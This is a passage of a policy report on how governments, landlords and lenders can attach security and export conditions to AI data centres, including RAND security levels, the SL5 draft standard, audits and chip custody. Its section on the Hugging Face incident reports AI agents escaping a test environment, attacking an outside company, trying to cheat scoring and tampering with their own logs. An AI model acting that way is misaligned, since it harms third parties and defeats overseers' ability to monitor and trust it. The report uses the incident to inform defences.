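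As written, this is one of the most complete sets of conditions available to any government. It specifies the requirement, the evidence, the verifiers and their access, and CFIUS can impose penalties or reopen its review. But the government does little of the checking itself. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits during the year. At that rate, one visit for each would take almost six years. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* gives 79 visits for the year before and attributes the lower monitoring figures partly to lapses in government funding. The Texas campus would therefore depend mainly on its own security officer and on verifiers it pays.

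It is also unclear how long such terms will last in future. The America First Investment Policy, a White House memorandum of February 2025, favours "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" over open-ended duties, as A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes. A deadline suits the removal of a banned vendor's routers, but a rule about who may log in needs to stay in force because the campus may hire a new vendor in its tenth year. The memorandum has had little visible effect on existing agreements so far, since CFIUS ended 23 of them in 2025 and 25 in 2024. The share of notices cleared with mitigation has halved since 2022, from about 14% to 7%, but Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* notes that the decline began before the current administration.

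The British system covers domestic buyers as well as foreign ones. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister who finds on the balance of probabilities that an acquisition endangers national security can make a binding final order that blocks the deal or attaches conditions to it. According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and made nine final orders, three of them linked to data infrastructure. Katten reports that eight of the nine allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions.

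Some of the conditions Britain places on investments would suit a data-centre campus with tenants. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* mentions orders that require an owner to get government approval before appointing an operator or leasing out part of a facility, and others that require security audits. The orders have no standard end date. Ministers can change them, as they did in February 2026 with an order on the alarm maker FireAngel.

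CFIUS agreements are confidential. The British government, by contrast, must publish a notice of every final order, but the notice may give little detail. In April 2026, ministers let Dunlop Bidco buy Manx Telecom, which supplies services to British government departments. According to the notice, *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026), Manx Telecom must set up a Cyber Security Group to "maintain the cyber security posture of the company", and a senior executive must oversee the group. The order itself may contain a proper test of that posture, but the notice does not, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken the condition.

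The UK plans to make notification mandatory for purchases of any data centre that a third party operates. The government rejected a minimum size because some small data centres are critical to national security, according to Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act*. But the duty arises when someone buys into a company, so a developer that builds a new campus would have no acquisition to notify. CFIUS has a similar gap, though it can review foreign purchases of land near military bases, ports and airports.

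### Public land

A government that owns the site can write terms into the lease, including terms on energy, much as a private landlord would. It doesn't need to find a security risk first, and the terms can stay in force for as long as the lease runs.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to attach such conditions to leases of federal land. Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025 directed agencies to find suitable sites, invite proposals and lease the land for AI data centres and clean energy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. According to PolicyRisk's (2025) summary, leases had to require developers to obtain enough new clean power to match the site's consumption hour by hour. Other terms covered cyber, physical and supply-chain security and the evaluation of AI models for national-security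 risks. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden also promised that some of the new capacity would go to small businesses and startups, and that American families would bear no new costs.

The terms on power would have been the easiest to verify, using a meter at the site and hourly records from the generators. The promise to families about their electricity bills would have been harder to check, because bills rise for many reasons and a verifier would have had to estimate what families would have paid without the campus.

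President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, a little over six months after Biden signed it. The White House objected to its "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). An executive order instructs agencies, and a developer is bound only by its lease, so revocation would not have removed the clean-power term from a lease already in force. However, agencies no longer had to include the term in new leases.

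Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), also offers federal land. It defines a data-centre project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of load for AI work. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorise the use of sites they identify. The Defense Department may lease land on military bases by competition, "subject to security and force protection considerations". The order does not require clean power or set a security standard for the computers or the models on them.

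The Energy Department selected four of its sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The order lets the department decide whether to require, for example, recorded vendor logins at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site. The department would also be responsible for putting that requirement in its invitation to developers and then in the lease. A term that appears only in the invitation may help the department choose a developer but does not bind the developer it chooses.

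In the Gulf, developers often hold long-term rights to use land without owning it. Hajjaji (2025), in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*, advises investors to register these rights properly and ensure they are transferable, especially when they serve as security for a loan. Using the rights as collateral complicates enforcement for a government landlord, because if it ends the lease when the operator breaks a security rule, the bank may lose its collateral over a fault it neither committed nor knew about. Banks therefore usually want the landlord to warn them first and give them time to fix the breach or find a new operator. The landlord can more safely allow this delay for an inefficient cooling system than for an open login route.

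### Public money

A subsidy can carry eligibility rules, which determine who may receive the money, and performance terms, which determine whether the recipient keeps getting it. Order 14318 promises loans, grants and tax incentives for "Qualifying Projects", but its tests concern eligibility. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A 150-megawatt campus with weak security qualifies on load alone, although the department that awards the money could still add performance terms.

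The order also gives federal agencies fewer occasions to set environmental conditions. It presumes that an agency lacks substantial control over a project when federal support is below 50% of the project's cost, so such support does not trigger a federal environmental review. A $10 billion campus could therefore receive $4.9 billion in federal loans without one. State permits would still apply, but the federal government would lose the review in which it normally identifies damage and asks a developer to reduce it.

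The Agriculture Department's rules for rural development show how an agency can turn the results of such a review into performance terms. Under the text on CustomsMobile in May 2025, the department wrote environmental measures into its funding commitments and into construction contracts "so as to be legally binding". For a data centre, such a measure might be a limit on noise from cooling fans, which an inspector can measure at the fence. The department and participating lenders monitored the measures during design, construction and later visits. If an applicant did not comply, the department suspended further payments. After the last payment, the rules provided only for unspecified "other measures".

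A tax exemption has the advantage that a government could withhold the next year's benefit if a company broke a condition, without having to recover money the company had already spent. According to Hajjaji, Saudi Arabia offers 30 years without corporate tax to companies that base their regional leadership in the kingdom. That condition has nothing to do with how a company runs its computers, but an exemption of this kind could also require an annual security audit.

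Public money can also buy a share of the computing. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips and funded both publicly and privately. On the EU's existing public supercomputers, the Union's share of computing time depends on its share of the cost. If public funds paid for 20% of a gigafactory under the same principle, public users would be entitled to 20,000 chips' worth of time, or about 175 million chip-hours a year. Scheduling records could show whether they received it, provided the contract specified what happens when public users leave their hours unused.

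The Commission's energy and security aims were much looser. Its 2025 plan mentioned energy and water efficiency and reliable supply chains. These aims may help a jury compare bids, but they become conditions only when the funding agreement states them as figures and named standards, such as a maximum PUE or a list of excluded suppliers.

Governments can also reward performance with priority instead of money. In March 2026 Australia published expectations for data centres that cover energy, water, skills and sovereign capability. According to w.media's *AirTrunk, CDC and Equinix back govt data centre rules* (2026), they are not formal regulation, but the federal government will use them to decide which projects to prioritise. Priority can be worth a great deal to a developer that is paying interest on a loan for land. But the government would need to write the developer's promises into the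 permit to enforce them after approval.

### Loans

A loan agreement can impose almost any lawful standard, because the borrower consents to it. The lenders set the terms, engineers and lawyers advise them on compliance, and the terms normally last until the borrower has repaid. The agreement sets and enforces standards mainly through representations, covenants and events of default. A representation is a statement of fact that the borrower makes on a given date. A covenant is a promise to do something, such as send a report, or not to do something. An event of default is a listed failure that allows the lenders to stop lending and demand early repayment.

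Take the rule from the start of this account, that outside vendors may log in only through a gateway that records the session. In a loan it might read as follows, with illustrative time limits:

> At signing and on the date of each drawdown, the borrower states that no outside vendor can log in to a server in the financed buildings except through the recorded gateway. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the borrower sends the lenders a report from a tester they have approved, who has tried to log in by other routes. If the borrower learns of another route, it tells the lenders within two business days and closes the route within 30 days. The lenders may withhold further drawdowns until the tester confirms the repair. An event of default occurs if the borrower misses the 30-day limit or makes a materially false statement under this clause. The borrower includes the same duties in every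 tenant's lease.

Suppose the loan is $1 billion in four tranches of $250 million. The borrower makes the first statement at signing and draws two tranches while construction goes well. In the tenth month, the tester finds that a cooling contractor's engineers can reach the servers through their maintenance connection. The borrower reports the fault on time, but the lenders hold back the third tranche, which the borrower had planned to draw the following week to pay its builders. The borrower closes the route in 12 days, the tester tries again and fails to reach the servers, and the lenders release the money.

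At this stage the clause works well, because a short delay hurts the borrower and costs the lenders almost nothing. Two years later, the borrower has drawn the full $1 billion, so the lenders have no tranche left to withhold. If the borrower now leaves a route open for 31 days, the lenders can declare a default and call in the loan. They probably won't, because the campus is earning money and demanding $1 billion early could bankrupt a borrower that has been paying on time. Lenders holding about two-thirds of the debt can usually waive a breach, and they may well do so in return for a fee. A smaller penalty would be more credible. If the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point until the tester confirmed the repair, the breach would cost the borrower $2.5 million over a full year.

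Borrowers also negotiate the wording and may offer to state only that no other route exists "to the best of their knowledge". The lenders would then have to show what the borrower knew as well as what the tester found. The fifth paragraph of the clause is just as important, because a tenant often controls its own servers and never signs the loan. Mondaq warned in 2026, before the November chip rule, that companies which merely house their tenants' chips can face liability under US export law, and advised them to find out who owns the chips and who uses them.

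The November rule gives lenders a financial reason to ask the same questions. The law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2 December 2026) identifies late chip delivery, lost customer revenue and lower collateral value as risks to a loan. It advises lenders to examine how far a project depends on particular customers and licences, and to write conditions and information rights that apply at funding and whenever customers, ownership or end uses change.

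A refused licence can leave a data-centre borrower unable to make its loan payments from income. For example, a hypothetical campus in Malaysia has operating income of $150 million a year and loan payments of $115 million, so income covers the payments 1.3 times. A Chinese tenant provides 30% of the income. If BIS refuses the licence this tenant needs, income falls to $105 million, or 0.91 times the payments. A careful lender would make the licence a condition precedent to funding, or lend only as much as the other tenants could support.

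Using chips as collateral is less straightforward, because a bank that seized them in Malaysia would generally need a licence to sell them to another local company. The exemption for American-owned buyers would help, but with fewer potential buyers, the chips would sell for less. Licensing delays can also hurt the borrower. Hajjaji reports that supply contracts in the Gulf increasingly excuse the supplier when a licence comes late, while the borrower's interest keeps accruing.

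Loan agreements are rarely public, and two weeks after the rule took effect the visible response was mostly legal advice. Banks will probably follow that advice, since a missing licence threatens their own repayment, but they are unlikely to enforce more than they need to protect it. PYMNTS, summarising an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis in June 2026, says that customers' certificates may not be enough when the surrounding circumstances look suspicious. A bank whose borrower pays on time has little reason to look for such circumstances, unless the agreement already obliges the borrower to pay someone else to do it. A government that wants the vendor clause enforced even when repayment is not at risk would need its own contract with the operator, because it has no rights under a loan it is not party to.

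### Whether conditions drive projects elsewhere

A developer that dislikes these terms can look for a site with fewer. Gulf governments compete for data centres with tax holidays, lighter regulation and fast licensing, according to Hajjaji, and Trump's order presents removing conditions as a way to build faster. If Texas demanded hourly clean power and an annual security test, some projects would probably go to Ohio or Riyadh. That could be worse than having no conditions, because the campus would still exist and Texas would have no authority over it.

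The risk that developers will move to places with laxer rules is a serious argument against attaching conditions to land and tax breaks, which hundreds of governments can offer. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because developers also choose sites for their power supply, construction time and distance from customers. A developer that builds in Riyadh instead of Texas is not necessarily avoiding a rule in Texas. Supposedly lax places also have rules. Saudi Arabia requires data centres to report their energy efficiency regularly, and Hajjaji says that regulators in the region may also require cybersecurity audits and minimum standards of physical security.

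The usual reply is that some inputs have few suppliers. A developer that leaves Texas will probably still be bound by US export terms on its chips. I would not apply this reply to every kind of condition.

BIS licenses exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, which justify rules about logins and customers far better than rules about water. Environmental standards depend mostly on landlords, subsidy providers and lenders, and a developer can replace all of them. A state-backed developer with its own capital may not need a bank.

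The scarcity may not last either. Each extra term on American chips makes a Chinese alternative somewhat more attractive, even if it is slower. The US government can probably impose terms that burden an operator little compared with the advantage of better chips, such as a recorded gateway. It would have more trouble imposing terms that shut out a third of the operator's customers.

Governments can also reward developers for complying, as Australia hopes to do with faster approvals. Three large operators, AirTrunk, CDC and Equinix, broadly endorsed the Australian expectations. Their support may simply reflect that large companies can meet the expectations more easily than smaller rivals can, but it suggests that moderate conditions need not deter investment.

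A developer also becomes less able to leave as it builds. Before construction it can choose among countries, but afterwards it has billions of dollars in buildings and grid connections that it cannot move. A government could exploit this by announcing strict conditions late, so investors may ask for a promise of stable rules before they commit their money. If the government sets out its conditions at the start, with a stated procedure for tightening them, investors can estimate what the conditions might cost and have less reason to demand that the rules never change.

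## Security standards and how an auditor checks them

A government or lender that wants a campus to be secure can draft every rule itself or cite a standard that specialists have already written. Citing one takes a single line of the contract, but it helps only if an auditor can check whether the campus meets the standard and the standard protects what the government or lender cares about.

### What needs protecting

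Model weights are usually the main concern. RAND, an American research institute, focused on them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of everything a company has spent on chips, data and research. A thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per 750 words. The files can run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal, and a company can also confine them to a few guarded servers. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, AI researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, where a data-centre audit would not find them.

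Research is harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method could therefore save a rival years, and it may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Conditions on a campus cover the code and documents there, but not what researchers say at a conference.

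Tenants also bring their customers' data to the campus, and everyone who depends on the rent needs the site to keep running. Keeping the site secure can conflict with keeping it running. At RAND's highest security level, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault, so an outage could last longer. A government worried about theft might accept the longer outage, while a lender might prefer the quicker repair.

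### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights. It then defined five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of the testing RAND lists |
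|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | External reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuing break-in tests, an elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Manual and automated attempts to extract the weights |
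| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported |

SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

A contract that required only "SL3" would be hard to enforce, because an SL3 system is defined as one that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and an auditor cannot observe that likelihood directly. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But a contract can include individual measures from the lists, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights, and specify a test for each.

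The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on security and audits, and wrote that no company yet met even SL3. Some companies may have improved since.

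RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Anyone verifying a campus abroad therefore has to consider the host government, as well as outsiders, as a possible thief. This is especially awkward in a place like Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also controls the operator's parent company.

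### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March it issued its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

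The draft is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, or controls. Many controls contain blanks. For example, one requires entrances with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the protected zones. An operator that promises only to follow SP 800-53 can fill in many of the blanks as it chooses, so a licence that relies on NIST standards, as the Data Center VEU programme did for security plans, has to specify what goes in them.

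The additions cover only measures that take years to prepare. A complete version would build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates the government's FedRAMP High baseline for cloud services. NIST is also preparing a profile to help organisations find gaps in their AI security. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists further drafts and workshops planned before the final version.

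Under the SL5 draft, the protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though encrypted lines may link several buildings. It contains "weight enclaves", which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that train, run or study the protected models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

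This arrangement suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the draft covers. It would not work for a public chatbot, because the public must not be able to reach anything on the protected network. If tenants of a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi serve customers online, the campus could probably meet the draft's requirements only in a separate part of the site.

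Each enclave must also fit within one facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly. Large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives. The drafters acknowledge that these rules could make training one model across several locations infeasible. If the Emirati authorities spread the later phases of their campus over several sites, a tenant that wanted SL5 might have to fit its largest training run into a single site.

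### Two terabytes at one megabit a second

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, even if an attacker controls the software inside. The draft sets no figure and lists the right one among its open questions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and that the limit is 1 megabit a second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days

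At 1 gigabit a second, which ordinary office equipment can handle, the same theft would take less than four and a half hours.

A link limited to one megabit a second can still support useful work. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token takes about 4 bytes, so the link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, it can serve about 600 people at once. That may be enough for a company's researchers, but not for a public service with millions of users.

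An attacker could also shorten the 185 days by compressing the model. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to about 46 days, with some loss of quality. If two enclaves held copies of the same model, the attacker could take half from each. A sound condition would cap the total outflow from all copies and account for compression. Even then, a thief could train a rival model on the protected model's answers, which leave the enclave legitimately.

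RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an excellent defence that need not disturb normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. They probably disagreed partly because they had different uses of a site in mind, since a limit that 600 researchers would hardly notice would shut down a chatbot.

### Decisions to make before construction

The protected zones follow the rules for rooms in which American officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and insulation against eavesdropping. The zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Dedicated power equipment stops outsiders from inferring activity from the power line. Inside the enclaves, the racks holding protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of a radio signal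 by a factor of ten billion.

Only people with the highest of five staff clearances may enter these zones unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The company grants the clearances itself, after background disclosures and interviews, and repeats the screening every 13 months for the highest clearance. Private employers cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the drafters are unsure whether private vetting is good enough. They also haven't decided how to screen people who are not US citizens, which a campus in Abu Dhabi would have to do routinely.

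Under these rules, an auditor without the top clearance needs an escort throughout the visit and can't bring a phone or a laptop with working Wi-Fi. A right to enter at 24 hours' notice is therefore of little use unless the operator keeps escorts available and the auditor has approved wired equipment ready.

The chips must protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the server around them. To do this, a chip must block the server from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, still depends on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not protect against physical attacks. Manufacturers have to design these features into the chip, so an operator cannot add them after delivery to meet a stricter condition.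 The operator can test a sample of chips before accepting a shipment.

| Decision | When to make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding, entrances and protected cable routes | Before construction | Adding them later means rebuilding |
| Which building will hold each enclave | Before construction | Enclaves cannot share a fast network |
| Security features of the chips | While the manufacturer is designing them | Nobody can add them to a finished chip |
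| Staff vetting | Well before opening | Recruiting and checking people takes time |
| Test frequency and list of approved software | Before opening, with later revisions | The operator can change these while the site runs |

The building rules fit naturally in a land lease or construction loan, because the landlord or lender deals with the developer before the walls go up. A bank could, for example, hold back part of the loan until an engineer has measured the shielding. An export licence for the chips, by contrast, may be issued after the building is finished.

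### One control through an audit

The NIST control on data theft requires an organisation to prevent it and to run tests at a frequency it chooses.

The contract limits all enclaves holding a given model to sending out a combined maximum of 1 megabit a second, and requires an independent auditor to test this every quarter. Two weeks before the test, the auditor requests a plan of every cable leaving the enclave, the settings of the device that enforces the limit, three months of traffic records and the approvals for any changes.

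On the day, she places a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers in the enclave and starts sending it out by the approved route. At the permitted speed, this should take about 22 hours. While it runs, she compares the cables in the room with the plan and finds one that isn't on it. The builders had used it to load software before the opening, and nobody had removed it. She sends a copy of the file through this cable, and the transfer takes 80 seconds.

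The auditor's finding identifies the cable, gives the time of 80 seconds, and calculates that a 2-terabyte model could have been sent out in under four and a half hours. Reporting only that "network controls need improvement" would be useless here. The finding lists the faulty plan as a separate problem, since a plan that omits one cable may omit others.

The operator disconnects the cable within the hour. Under the contract, it has 30 days to remove the cable, correct the plan and explain why earlier checks missed the mistake. On the 26th day, a different auditor repeats the test without saying in advance which connections he will try. The approved route again takes 22 hours and he finds no other way out, so he closes the finding.

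The verifier cannot be certain whether somebody had already used the cable. If the equipment recorded its traffic, he can look for a large transfer in the months before the test. Otherwise, he has to decide whether to treat the model as possibly stolen. A contract should specify which records the operator must keep and for how long, because nobody can recreate them afterwards.

### Certificates, monitoring and attempted break-ins

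A certificate states that a site met a list of requirements on a particular date. It is fairly cheap and gives a yes or no answer, so it works well as a condition precedent to a loan tranche or chip shipment. But it can be out of date the next day if a contractor plugs in a cable. Its value also depends on who issues it. The SL5 draft has a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the protected zones, and asks whether this gives meaningful assurance.

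Continuous monitoring is better than periodic testing for checking a condition that must always hold. Quarterly tests are not enough on their own, because in 90 days an attacker staying within the limit of 1 megabit per second could remove almost half of a 2-terabyte model. A traffic counter could reveal the steady flow within days, but someone has to read the alerts, and an intruder may alter the records. RAND's SL4 measures therefore include protecting monitoring logs with hardware. The verifier can also request attestation at intervals to confirm that the chips are still running approved software.

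Adversarial testing means paying skilled people to try to break in. The operator can hardly dispute a successful break-in, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have had too little time or skill. Five testers working for a month cannot imitate 1,000 experts working for years. The test is more informative if the operator gives the testers designs, code and an ordinary employee's login, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, because they then start from a position that a real attacker might need a year to reach.

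A lender concerned about ordinary crime could reasonably accept a certificate and a yearly break-in test. A government that wants protection from other states needs continuous monitoring as well, and probably testers who have worked against intelligence agencies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI test environment failed to contain the AI models inside it. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them were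 apparently trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

For an auditor, the delay in detecting the escape matters as much as the escape itself. In one week, an attacker limited to 1 megabit a second could remove about 76 gigabytes, or 4% of a 2-terabyte model. Without a limit, an attacker could have copied the whole model many times before anyone noticed. The agents had also worked on a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An operator's logs are therefore weak evidence of isolation if the software under test can change them.

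The incident shows that an operator can mistakenly believe a system is isolated. It does not prove that physical isolation fails, since these agents evidently had some route to the internet. It was not the only such incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions 44 cases, collected by the testing organisation METR and published in May, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of them escaped from test environments.

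The SL5 draft of March 2026 recognises that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could sabotage research or copy itself out. It treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to it. The draft argues that defences against states largely overlap with those needed against a misaligned model. This is plausible for the bandwidth limit, which works the same way whoever is sending the data. The argument is less convincing for the confined machines on which models would run their own experiments, because the OpenAI agents also started in a confined environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

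### Who audits, and who pays

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine the incident. Axios reports that three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The two organisations published 91 pages. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. The reviewers could criticise what they saw, but OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, and the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. Forlini relied on OpenAI's report for the earlier events and for the days when OpenAI failed to notice the breach.

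A contract can prevent this by letting the verifier choose the auditor and letting the auditor set the scope of the audit. The operator can still pay, preferably into an account that the verifier controls, but the auditor should earn nothing else from the operator. BIS already applies a similar rule to the laboratories that test chips bound for China. The auditor also needs the right to send the report straight to the verifier, so that the operator cannot soften the findings first.

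Finding enough auditors may be harder than writing these rules. A single organisation, METR, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder, which suggests that the field is small. If one organisation assesses most of the industry, it may hesitate to offend a company whose cooperation it will need again. People who can test whether defences would stop an intelligence agency are presumably scarcer still, and many of them work for governments. The host of a foreign campus may not want another country's former intelligence officers inspecting its servers.

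The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that also includes a role for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may increase demand for auditors, but a lender or licensing agency will have a right to their findings only if its own contract or licence grants one.

### The cost of delay and the cost of theft

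RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level. For a large campus, the biggest cost may be delay. If the first gigawatt costs $30 billion and investors need a return of 8% a year, each month the finished site stands idle costs them about $200 million. Training Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the best models of its time, cost about the same (nearly $200 million), and training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, according to estimates cited by RAND.

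Newer models probably cost much more, and Belfield expected training runs to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars. If a model cost $2 billion and a theft would destroy its entire value, the extra security would have to reduce the chance of theft by 30 percentage points to recoup the $600 million cost of three idle months. In reality the owner would keep its own copy and lose only part of the value, so the reduction would have to be even larger.

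On these numbers, a company that considered only its own finances would not leave a finished campus idle to reach SL5. The calculation understates the benefit of securing the building, which would protect many models over its lifetime. It also omits harm to everyone else, such as attacks on hospitals using a stolen model. Because the company would not bear most of that harm, a government has reason to require more security than the company would choose.

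Most of the delay is also avoidable if the parties decide early. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, though it does not expect them to work at that level today. To switch that quickly, they need the building, chips and staff to be ready. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise organisations that may need the highest levels to plan now for the items that take longest. A developer could build a single 100-megawatt hall to the stricter standard and leave the rest of the campus at a lower level. If no tenant ever needed SL5, the developer would have overpaid for one of the ten buildings in the first gigawatt.

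## Checking where the chips are and who holds them

Guards and recorded logins at a campus protect only the chips that are still there, so they don't help if an operator receives 10,000 chips under an export licence and secretly resells 1,000 of them to China. A verifier therefore needs to know where each chip is and which company holds it, from the day it leaves the factory until it is destroyed.

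### The chain of custody

Manufacturers give chips and servers serial numbers. The exporter can list the numbers in each shipment, and every company that later receives the chips can sign for the same numbers. These signatures form a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held each chip. If a chip disappears, the verifier starts with the last company that signed for it.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, chipmakers used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. Paper and electronic records are cheaper, but they are useful only if the verifier can compare records from parties that are independent of each other.

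| Stage | Record | How a chip could go missing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | Serial numbers on the export papers | The buyer is a shell company | Ownership papers and a visit to the address |
| Delivery | Operator's signed receipt | Some crates go elsewhere on the way | Compare the carrier's, customs' and operator's counts |
| Installation | Rack position and the chip's first attestation | The crates stay sealed and leave later | Set a deadline for the first attestation |
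| Repair | Return papers | A working chip leaves as a "failed" one | Manufacturer confirms each number it receives |
| Resale | Licence and the new holder's receipt | The new holder passes the chip on | The same checks as for the first buyer |
| Disposal | Destruction certificate | A scrap dealer sells the chip | Watch the destruction |

Repairs are an easily overlooked way to divert working chips. If 5% of chips failed each year, a campus with 100,000 chips would legitimately send away 5,000 a year, and a few hundred working chips among them would attract little attention. Only the manufacturer can confirm which chips came back to it, so a condition should require the manufacturer to send that list directly to the verifier.

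### What an inspector can count

The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000 chips, which would fill roughly 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. An inspector can walk past all of these and spot the empty ones. Checking every serial number would take far longer and might interrupt the tenants' work, so she would check a random sample, drawn from the exporter's shipping list rather than the operator's inventory. If 1% of the chips have gone, the chance that she finds all of 300 randomly chosen chips in place is:

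0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She has a 95% chance of discovering that something is wrong. But 1% of this campus is 1,000 chips. To have the same chance of discovering a problem when only 100 are missing, she would need to check nearly 3,000.

An operator could move a label from a missing server to an empty casing. The inspector should therefore also request attestation from each chip in the sample, because the key inside the chip is much harder to move than a label.

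BIS cannot do many such inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, reports that BIS struggles with its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. In Malaysia alone, 55 approved data-centre projects have begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A team that spent a week on each would need more than a year to visit them all.

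Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites itself after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the checks or what penalties customers would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia is also not the ideal inspector, because finding that a good customer has been reselling chips could hurt its own sales.

### What investigators allege about smuggling

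Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual method of smuggling chips into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them to China and vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The first sale can look proper on paper, so records from after delivery matter most.

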